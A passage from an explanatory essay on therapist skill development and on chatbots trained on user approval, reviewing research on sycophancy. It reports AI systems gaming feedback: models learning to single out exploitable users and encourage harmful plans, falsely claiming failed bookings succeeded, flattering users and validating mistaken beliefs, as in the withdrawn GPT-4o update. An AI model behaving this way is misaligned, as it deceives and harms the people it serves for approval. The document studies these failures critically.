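A gain of 0.25 would be worth having. If every client at the university center had improved by that much more, about 52 percent would have finished outside the clinical range instead of 42 percent. The gain is also surprisingly large. If the therapist effect is 5 percent, it is slightly more than the gap between an average therapist and one who is a standard deviation better. So either the agency's typical therapist became better than most of their colleagues had been at the start, or something other than therapists' skill was also improving.

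The gain may have causes other than growth in skill. The agency had no comparison group, so we don't know how its results would have changed without the program. Its clients may have become easier to treat, or they may have started answering the questionnaire more favorably once therapists paid more attention to it. Therapists may also have gradually learned to use the scores. In the trials that de Jong and colleagues pooled, feedback on clients' progress improved outcomes by an average of 0.15, so this could explain more than half of the 0.25 gain. That would help clients, but the therapists might only be getting better at adjusting treatment in individual cases, not becoming more skilled.

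Access to scores can't be the whole explanation, though, because the university therapists also had the scores and didn't improve. The agency's case reviews, consultation and practice may have made the difference, but we can't tell from the study which of them mattered. Discussing a stalled case with a consultant is also closer to ordinary supervision than to rehearsing a reply ten times.

*Transforming the Effectiveness and Equity of a Psychological Therapy Service* (James, Saxon and Barkham, 2024) describes a similar combination in an English public service. Managers first made changes to improve patients' outcomes, and practitioners then received individual feedback based on the principles of deliberate practice. James and colleagues conclude that this is a feasible way to improve results and reduce the differences between practitioners. But this was a case study of one service, and the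 feedback was added to the managers' changes.

A German trial called DeeP should give a better answer. Berning, Sell and colleagues (2024) describe the plan for 240 trainees and about 1,000 of their patients in *Effects of deliberate practice and structured feedback in psychotherapy training (DeeP)*. The researchers randomly assign trainees to deliberate practice, feedback on a structured scale, both, or conventional teaching. All four groups attend three four-hour workshops on the same subject over six months, so any difference should come from the method rather than extra hours. The trial measures trainees' interpersonal skills and patients' symptoms, which patients report after each session for 24 weeks. Results don't appear to be out yet.

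Even this trial may be too small. With about 250 patients per group, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the true d is at least about 0.25. To reach that, 12 hours of workshops would have to produce as much improvement as the Canadian agency achieved in seven years. Comparing patients' scores over many weeks will make the trial somewhat more sensitive, but finding no difference in symptoms would still not rule out a small, useful effect.

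### How much practice can explain

Critics of deliberate practice say that it explains less of expertise than Ericsson claimed. In 2014, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald pooled studies from several fields and found that practice explained 26 percent of the differences in performance in games, 21 percent in music and 18 percent in sports, but less than 1 percent in professions. The rest must come from factors such as ability, starting age, and errors in measuring practice and performance.

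Ericsson replied that the analysis counted many activities that weren't deliberate practice, because they lacked a teacher, individual goals or immediate feedback. Miller and colleagues, who also defend the method, read the numbers more generously. They cite this analysis and others as showing correlations of 0.38 to 0.61 between practice and performance, which correspond to about 14 to 37 percent of the differences in performance. But those figures come from many kinds of activity, and psychotherapy lacks the quick, clear results of chess or the violin.

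Ericsson's objection is reasonable, since someone who reads a journal for an hour isn't rehearsing anything. But it also weakens the evidence for deliberate practice for therapists. The 2015 study asked about time spent alone on a wide range of activities, including reading and thinking over past sessions. Miller describes the 2025 trial on difficult conversations as the first study to meet all four criteria for deliberate practice. By that standard, neither the 2015 study nor the agency study qualifies, and the 2025 trial, the only one that does, measured replies to videos. Advocates can't dismiss the Swedish trial for departing from the definition while relying on other studies that also depart from it.

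Better measurement would help settle this. Blümel, Schmidt-Pleines and colleagues (2026) aimed to develop instruments for assessing deliberate practice among therapists in *Are We Practicing Deliberately?*, so that future studies don't have to rely on a rough estimate of weekly hours.

### Practicing with AI clients

Deliberate practice takes a lot of a coach's time, and trainees can't ask a real client to keep repeating an angry remark so they can practice replying to it. Researchers have therefore begun using language models to play clients, score trainees' replies and suggest better ones.

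Louie and Yang (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, randomly assigned 94 novice counselors to practice with AI clients, with or without AI feedback. Those who received feedback got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what clients had said. Those who only practiced didn't improve at either skill and became less empathic. In interviews, they still focused on solving clients' problems, while the feedback had helped the other group to listen. This fits the research showing that therapists often don't improve with experience.

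*Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 43 novice counselors replied to ten statements by resistant clients and then revised their replies. Those who received AI scores and explanations improved their replies more than those who revised unaided. But the researchers used their own AI model to judge the revised replies, so the counselors may have learned to satisfy that model. The experiment also didn't test the counselors on new statements.

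Classroom use has been less well received. *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training* (Converse, Louie and colleagues, 2026) describes adding an AI system called CARE to a two-term course at an American university. In the first term, students could submit recorded role-plays for AI feedback. The nine who completed the survey found their classmates' feedback more constructive than the AI's. They complained that the AI made transcription errors and focused too narrowly on empathy, though they liked its suggestions for rewording.

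In the second term, 25 students compared spoken conversations with AI patients to an established exercise, in which they recorded replies to videos of actors and got feedback from instructors. They rated the established exercise higher for learning from mistakes. Eighty percent said the AI patients didn't detect pauses, a serious flaw in training for a job where silence can mean a great deal. But students valued being able to carry on a conversation, which the videos didn't allow.

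These ratings measure what students thought of the tools, not what they learned. Chow and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether students and teachers can judge which methods work best. *Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Psychotherapy Fidelity Assessment* notes that researchers still evaluate many virtual-patient systems mainly on usability, satisfaction or realism rather than with objective tests of competence.

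*The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice* (Malins, Figueredo and Saxon, 2026) reports a study involving real clients. Nine therapists in England's National Health Service (NHS) received 32 hours of deliberate practice over ten weeks. To help them identify what to practice, software analyzed recordings of therapy sessions and predicted whether the client was likely to improve. *Deliberate practice training approach could improve effectiveness of psychological therapy* (2026), a press release from NIHR ARC East Midlands, which supported the research, says the software identified off-track sessions with about 90 percent accuracy.

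The therapists' skill scores rose by more than two standard deviations. Depression reliably improved in 58 percent of the 97 clients seen in the ten weeks before the training and in 61 percent of the 79 seen during it. For anxiety, the share rose from 65 to 75 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, which the press release doesn't mention. With so few clients, the margin of error on the ten-point gain is about 14 points either way, so the true change could be a large improvement or a slight decline.

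The study had no comparison group, and some of the clients finished treatment before their therapists finished training. It also can't show how much the software contributed, because few clients agreed to let it analyze their sessions. Many were uneasy about AI and did not trust the system with their recordings.

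## What an AI system learns when user approval is the reward

Therapists rarely see enough outcomes to learn from them. A company with a popular chatbot gets far more feedback than any therapist, but most of it shows only whether a user liked a reply. Training the chatbot to earn approval will probably make it better at doing so. Whether it also becomes a better counselor depends on how closely approval matches what helps people.

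### From a thumbs up to a new version

Meta has published an unusually detailed account of training on users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Only about one reply in 1,000 got one, but the chatbot had so many users that the researchers could assemble a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, along with up to ten turns of the conversation before each reply.

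The researchers used these examples to train a reward model that predicted how likely a reply was to get a heart. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The chatbot wrote four replies to each message in a large collection, and the researchers trained it to favor the highest-scoring ones. One round of training took a day or two. Meta then gave the new versions to randomly chosen users and counted the hearts.

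A company can repeat this cycle indefinitely, training each version on users' reactions to the previous version's replies. A small shift in tone can therefore grow from one round to the next.

When a user sends a heart, the company can't tell why. The user may have liked the last reply or an earlier one, or been glad the conversation was ending. The company also can't see how the same user would have reacted to a different reply, or how they felt a month later.

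### Why more feedback doesn't correct a wrong lesson

Suppose a user writes that a friend has stopped answering messages and must never have cared. A candid reply suggests other explanations and asks what happened when they last met. A validating reply agrees that the friend never cared. In this invented example, 60 percent of users approve of the candid reply when they read it, and 75 percent approve of the validating one. A month later, users who got the candid reply are slightly better off, and those who got the validating reply are slightly worse off.

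The margin of error on the 15-point gap depends on n, the number of ratings each reply gets:

margin = 1.96 × √((0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / n)

| Ratings of each reply | Margin of error on the gap | Chance that the candid reply gets more approval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 points | 17% |
| 100 | 13 points | 1% |
| 1,000 | 4 points | Practically zero |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | Practically zero |

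The margin of error comes from noise, the random variation in who happens to rate which reply. Collecting a hundred times as many ratings makes the margin ten times smaller. More ratings don't remove bias, which pushes every batch of ratings the same way. Here the bias is that users approve more of the reply that does them less good. After 1,000 ratings of each reply, the company can be almost certain that users prefer the validating one, but it would be wrong to conclude that this reply is better for them.

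A therapist who judged the two replies by clients' reactions would face the same bias. But with ten clients for each reply, the candid one would come out ahead about one time in six and tie about one time in seven. Because of this noise, therapists learn little from experience, and a therapist would need about 1,570 clients per method to detect a small improvement. The noise also makes therapists slower to learn something false, whereas an AI system has enough data to learn a wrong lesson with confidence.

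Meta's data show that a company can measure approval precisely. Han and colleagues used their reward model to score ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had trained to get heart reactions. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when real users tried those versions. This much data would be a huge advantage if it recorded recovery instead of approval.

### How training magnifies a preference

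Most users in the example liked both replies, so you might expect training to make the chatbot only a little more validating. It can do much more than that. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the standard method, which raises the reward while limiting how far the model can move from where it began. With two possible replies, their formula becomes

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

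Suppose a chatbot can give a validating reply or a candid one, and its reward is the logarithm of the odds that a user approves. Those odds are 3 to 1 for the validating reply and 1.5 to 1 for the candid one. If β is how hard the training pushes for reward, each unit of β doubles the chatbot's odds of giving the validating reply instead of the candid one. A chatbot that originally validated 20 percent of the time would do so 33 percent of the time with a β of 1, 67 percent with a β of 3, and 89 percent with a β of 5, even though users' tastes are the same in all three cases.

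Training can also make a model more candid if the reward favors candor. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a suggested wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a reward model choose the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets. Sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favored agreement and fell on the others.

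Shapira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the bias is worse when people rate replies to their own messages, because those people may share the mistake. Paid raters usually judge replies to other people's messages, but someone who confides in a chatbot and clicks thumbs up or down is always judging a reply to their own.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole cycle in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They studied gameable feedback, which a system can make positive without helping the person who gives it, or even while harming them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all their scenarios.

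In the setting the researchers called therapy-talk, a simulated user described a problem such as gambling, drinking or violent anger, and the chatbot replied once. A language model playing the user then rated the reply from 1 to 10. Of every 160 conversations, the researchers treated the ten rated highest as thumbs up and the ten rated lowest as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot toward the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with the new version.

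At first, all the simulated users wanted to do something harmful and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds, and its encouragement became more extreme as training went on. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to keep it from being noticed.

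Real clients vary much more than this, and many would appreciate hearing a hard truth. So the researchers had most users rate sound advice highly and only a minority give gameable feedback. Even when that minority was 2 percent of users, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving the others appropriate advice. This earns more approval than treating everyone alike, because each user gets the kind of reply they rate highly.

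The model recognized these users from notes that imitated a chatbot's memory and might describe someone as easily persuaded. In one version, half the users gave gameable feedback, and the notes differed only in saying that those users liked red and the rest liked blue. The model learned to use that difference too. In another version, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to identify the gameable users during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and in 20 percent of those with other users.

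### Safety measures that helped only partly

Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up to three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful replies in therapy-talk. But they improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which could have reassured a developer who relied on those tests.

The tests often missed the problem. Training a model on feedback it could game often left its scores unchanged, and when only 2 percent of users in therapy conversations gave such feedback, it scored the same as the original model. A general test may not include users like those the model has learned to exploit.

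The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In therapy-talk, the model could still learn harmful behavior from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In another setting, the chatbot tried to book travel or tickets with a tool that always failed, and it learned to tell users the booking had succeeded. Filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognize as misconduct.

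When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Training had never rewarded the model for written reasoning, so these justifications seem to have been a side effect of learning to give such advice.

The study's main limitation is that all the users were simulated. The researchers decided what these users would like, so the study can't show how many real users would reward encouragement to drink or steal. The models were also small. The largest had 27 billion weights, and the researchers tested it less thoroughly. Each therapy-talk conversation ended after one reply, so a user who followed bad advice could not come back and complain. The results show what this kind of training can do if some users reward harm, and Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough.

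### Larger models are safer only in some settings

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) extended the experiment to 11 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights. Half the simulated users gave feedback that the models could game. In therapy-talk, the larger a model was, the less it tended to learn to exploit these users, with a correlation of −0.84 between a model's size and its worst behavior. Safety training seems to explain this, because two 7-billion-weight models without it did about as badly as the smallest chatbots.

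The pattern reversed when users asked a general chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking to lose weight. There the correlation between model size and harm was +0.81, so larger models did worse. To find out why, the researchers changed this setting step by step. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation. The results resembled those for therapy-talk only when the researchers also described vulnerable users as vulnerable and stopped those users from writing in a way that invited validation. Larger models apparently respond more to explicit warnings, but are also better at detecting when a user wants approval.

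This matters because many people seek emotional support from general chatbots, which may not have been instructed to act as therapists or told that the user is vulnerable. However, the study used simulated users and models far smaller than today's leading ones.

### What real users rewarded

In Meta's live test with real users, Han and colleagues compared a baseline chatbot with two versions trained to get heart reactions, one moderately and one aggressively. Each of the three chatbots received at least a million messages.

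| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts in training | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts remained rare, rising from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies with the aggressive version, but the chatbot became noticeably more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also began ending conversations for no reason. It had learned to say goodbye because users tend to give a heart as they leave, so many of the hearts in the training data were on goodbyes.

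Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user said their day was going badly. The baseline model asked what was on their mind, which a counselor would usually want to know. The reply the reward model preferred dropped the question, added that tough times are temporary, and listed resources.

Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so this kind of training can increase approval most in emotional conversations. The study didn't measure whether users felt better afterward. Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. But continued use doesn't show that users are recovering. The university therapists, for example, got slightly better at keeping clients without getting better at treating them.

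The live test also casts some doubt on simulated users. Eshuijs and colleagues found that asking a question raised the approval of their simulated users in both advice settings, whereas Meta's training on heart reactions from real users made questions rarer. The two studies differ in many ways, but a company that relied on simulated users could easily misjudge something as simple as whether users like being asked questions.

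User ratings of Claude suggest that approval can favor more serious problems than cheerfulness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over personal judgments and decisions. For example, Claude might confirm that a user is being persecuted, or write the user's messages to a partner word for word. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a thumbs up more often than average. Severe cases were rare, and users who leave ratings may not be typical. But training on these ratings without correction would reward some of the most worrying conversations.

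### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains the training and testing. It says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

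OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, as well as fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Neither account reports an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we don't know how much of the problem it caused.

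The update passed several checks before release. Its scores on standard tests generally looked good. Safety tests focused on malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In a small live trial, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but its release checks did not include a test for it. The company gave more weight to the trial users' response than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

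That trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Training had just pushed the model toward replies that users would rate highly, so a sycophantic model should do well on such a test.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

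OpenAI then said that problems with a model's behavior, including deception and personality, could now block a launch even when live trials looked good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The company said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work.

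OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help if people come to resent flattery after a few weeks, but it would help less with someone who stays satisfied for months while remaining just as depressed.

### Other sources of sycophancy

Training on approval isn't the only cause of sycophancy, and it may not be the main one. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The developers had trained each model first on a large body of text, then on examples of good replies, and finally on preferences between replies. The researchers ran three sycophancy tests on each model, and preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

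Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. One test measures how readily a model validates people who ask for personal advice, accepts their framing and avoids giving direct guidance. Models scored between 41 and 53 percent before training on example replies and between 75 and 84 percent afterward. Preference training then changed the score by no more than four points.

These models had between 3 and 8 billion weights, and the result may not apply to a company that trains on ratings from its own users. OpenAI's experience suggests that adding an approval signal to a finished product can matter a great deal. But Yang and colleagues give good reason to doubt that dropping thumbs-up data would by itself make a chatbot candid. Developers choose the example replies, so they and the users who rate the chatbot share responsibility for any lack of candor.

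Training a model to be warm can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and by about 11 when users had stated a mistaken belief. *Position* (2026) argues that when raters reward affirmation, models learn to confuse emotional support with endorsement. A counselor has to distinguish the two. For example, saying "That sounds lonely" to a client who complains about a friend can be true and comforting even if the friend did nothing wrong.

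Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with judges whose instructions either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasizing these values increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points, a modest effect, especially since the researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble. Placing a profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, an increase of about 7 points across 14 models. Chatbots with memory do something similar when they add saved notes to a conversation.

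### What companies do with feedback now

OpenAI has confirmed that it uses thumbs up and thumbs down in training, but it didn't say in either of its accounts how much they count. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, write that developers now also train on examples generated from written principles, though human feedback still plays a central role. Anthropic tests new versions of Claude on conversations that users rated. Meta didn't say in its paper on the experiment whether it adopted either trained version.

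Companion apps, which offer users an AI friend or partner, have gone further. Williams and colleagues cite Replika and Chai as companies that have retrained their chatbots on users' reactions. The paper they cite on Chai has "engagement" in its title, and a company that charges for companionship has an obvious interest in keeping users engaged. Much less is public about apps built for counseling, so users and regulators can't easily tell whether those apps learn from ratings, symptom scores or neither.

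### Users who prefer candor

Many users don't want flattery, which is the best argument for continuing to use their feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people chose between replies. They calculated how often people chose the more validating reply and subtracted how often they chose the less validating one. They also separated out cases where the user was right, since agreeing with a correct user isn't sycophancy.

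| Collection | Who judged | All claims | Mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for validation was weak, and in all three collections the most common result was two equally validating replies. The preference was also often strongest where agreement was appropriate. This is evidence against the idea that people simply reward agreement.

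Chatbot Arena is the exception. It is also the collection most like everyday use, because its judges are ordinary users choosing between replies on an open website. When someone made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, the more validating reply had a 23-point advantage. People often make such claims when they talk about a breakup or a family quarrel. The result fits Shapira and colleagues' suspicion about people who rate replies to their own messages, although the three collections also differ in many other ways.

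Some people who dislike flattery may stop giving feedback. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analyzed online discussions and found users who, after noticing sycophancy, used the chatbot only for practical tasks. If these users stop confiding in it, the ratings on emotional conversations come increasingly from people who like its manner. Therapists have a similar problem when they judge their work only by the clients who stayed.

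Companies can use approval in training while limiting its effect on the model. The simplest way is to give it little weight, as in Meta's moderate version, which received 9.7 percent more hearts with a 4 percent drop in helpfulness. Han and colleagues also suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreeing with a user's false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. Applying this penalty requires software that can recognize agreement, which is hard to detect when a reply endorses someone's view only by leaving things out.

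Approval is most useful for problems that users can judge immediately. People can tell when a reply is confusing, cold or about the wrong subject, and OpenAI notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. People are worse at judging whether they needed to be challenged. The experiment with 2 percent gameable users shows why a company can't rely on most people preferring candor. A chatbot that adapts to each person can be candid with that majority and still give harmful advice to the few who reward it.

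## Whether replies that please users also help them

In human therapy, clients' ratings are only loosely related to their recovery, and even that relationship can disappear once someone starts trying to get high ratings.

### How closely ratings follow recovery

The largest body of evidence concerns the working alliance. Fluckiger (2018) pooled 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. The correlation was almost the same for internet-based therapy (0.275). Of two patients picked at random, the one with the stronger alliance would have the better outcome about 59 percent of the time, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

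Satisfaction may be a little more closely related to symptoms, though the evidence comes from individual studies. *A digital Norwegian version of the client satisfaction questionnaire 8* reports a correlation of 0.36 between satisfaction and improvement among 323 outpatients. *Measuring patient satisfaction with four items* reports a correlation of 0.46 among 433 outpatients, and 0.53 between satisfaction and how well people functioned after treatment. With a correlation of 0.46, the more satisfied of two clients would have improved more about 65 percent of the time.

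Clients may be satisfied because they recovered, rather than the other way round. This objection applies less to the alliance studies because, according to *Psychotherapy Works*, researchers mostly measured alliance once during therapy and outcome at the end. Some clients may still have been improving already when they rated the alliance. But therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results, which is harder to explain by early improvement in particular clients.

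Asking clients for more kinds of ratings may add little new information. *A meta-analysis of multicultural competencies and psychotherapy process and outcome* (2015) pooled 18 studies in which clients rated how well their therapist handled cultural differences. Those ratings correlated at 0.75 with measures of the therapy, such as alliance and satisfaction, but at only 0.29 with outcome. Clients who like a therapist probably rate them well on everything.

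### What happens when someone pursues the rating

Suppose a client's rating depends on how much the therapist helped and how much the therapist flattered them, and that flattery does slight harm:

rating = help + flattery

outcome = help − 0.2 × flattery + other influences

Suppose also that help and flattery vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that other influences on outcomes, such as a new job or a divorce, have a standard deviation of 1.74. The correlation between rating and outcome is then 0.28, about what Fluckiger found for alliance. A client whose rating is 1 point higher has an outcome 0.4 points better on average, but a therapist who raises ratings by 1 point through flattery alone makes outcomes 0.2 points worse. A manager who saw only the average relationship might reasonably conclude that higher ratings are worth pursuing.

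The numbers are invented, but the problem is general. A correlation describes how ratings and outcomes vary together when people behave as usual. If people start trying to raise the ratings, the effect on outcomes depends on how they do it. A therapist who explains the purpose of an exercise more clearly might improve both the alliance and the outcome. Flattery might raise only the rating, and it is easier, since it takes one sentence, while helping someone may take months and require saying things they don't want to hear.

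### When validation is good treatment

Good counselors sometimes validate their clients. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) cite research suggesting that talking about suicidal thoughts can benefit patients, and note that acknowledging the feelings behind those thoughts can help. But dwelling on fantasies of suicide may make matters worse.

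Some chatbot users say that validation was what they needed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. By a rough keyword count, 10 percent of the discussion was positive about the chatbot's agreeable manner and 9.5 percent was negative. Some of the people who valued it were isolated, had low self-esteem or were dealing with trauma. Some said it had helped them recognize abuse or get through a crisis, and a few credited it with saving their lives.

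These accounts are plausible, though they don't show how the users would have fared with a more candid chatbot. Someone whose partner has blamed them for years for the partner's own violence may need to hear plainly that it wasn't their fault. Agreement is accurate in that case and corrects a false belief. One forum user compared ChatGPT's manner to the "unconditional positive regard" that the psychologist Carl Rogers considered essential to therapy. But Rogers meant accepting the client as a person, which doesn't require agreeing with the client's every conclusion.

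Validation can also keep a problem going. Suppose a man with social anxiety says he would rather skip a friend's wedding. Telling him to protect his peace will please him and spare him a difficult evening, but he loses a chance to find out that he could cope. A counselor could say that his dread makes sense and then help him plan to stay for an hour. Someone who goes over the same breakup every night may feel understood each time without getting closer to moving on. On the Reddit forum, a user with anxiety described asking ChatGPT for statistics about illnesses. It supplied them without question and offered more, which fed the worry.

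People who hold a false belief may take agreement as confirmation of it. Moore and colleagues point to a theory of psychosis in which an unusual idea is more likely to grow into a delusion if other people validate it without checking it against reality. A counselor can acknowledge how frightening it is to feel watched without agreeing that anyone is watching.

The same sentence may therefore help one person and harm another, or help someone on the first night and harm them on the thirtieth. A rating of one reply can't show whether it helped or harmed.

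Some users try to correct for flattery. People on the forum tested ChatGPT by proposing bad ideas, compared its answers with those of other chatbots, or asked questions without hinting at the answer they wanted. About 8 percent of the discussion concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT less agreeable. But these methods help only people who already suspect that the chatbot is flattering them.

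### Advice about conflicts

Many people don't suspect that a chatbot is being sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often chatbots side with users and then tested how this affects people. Participants often described a sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest.

For the first part, the researchers gave messages to 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. They counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, leaving out replies that took no clear position. On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39 percent of the time. The models' average was 48 percent higher, which seems to mean 48 percentage points higher, for a rate of 87 percent. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's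 signature, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had ruled against the writer, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had hung their trash on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted answer was that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate. Reddit voters have their own biases, but Cheng and colleagues report that the finding held when they used other judges, such as paid crowdworkers.

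The second part consisted of three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares participants who got endorsement with those who got criticism.

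| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, the two groups differed by about 1 point on a seven-point scale in how strongly they believed they were right, and by half a point in how willing they were to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had been criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had been endorsed.

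Participants also preferred the replies that endorsed them. They rated these replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the source 6 to 9 percent more, and were 13 percent more likely to say they would come back. People trusted a reply less when they knew it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Changing the tone didn't alter the effect on their judgment either, so a company could make a chatbot sound less gushing without improving its advice.

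The study may overstate the effect of validation alone. The comparison chatbot criticized people, so some of the gap probably comes from criticism making them readier to apologize. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) instead compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

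It is also unclear whether the participants in the live chat were worse off, because nobody had established who was at fault in their conflicts, and some may have been right not to apologize. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem, because the community had already judged the conduct to be wrong, but the participants had nothing at stake. None of the experiments tracked what later happened to people's relationships.

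### Weeks of use

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment in which they randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were to have 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers wrote the topics around decisions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so validation could do some harm.

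People who talked to the sycophantic version felt better and more understood after each conversation. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. But they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who had the neutral version (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). They spent no less time with others, and their emotional well-being was no different. Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be replicated. The study's main effects were no stronger among people with weak social ties, so the result does not seem to depend on a small group of vulnerable people.

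In another experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without knowing which was which, and 54.6 percent wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. So people may know they are choosing comfort over advice, which would make approval an even poorer measure of how much a reply helped.

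Warmth is separate from agreement. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment on warmth with 2,028 British adults. The researchers strengthened or weakened a pattern in a Meta model's internal activity that made it seek a relationship with the user, for example by expressing emotion, claiming personal experiences or showing an interest in the user's life. This produced five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, some about personal matters and others about British politics.

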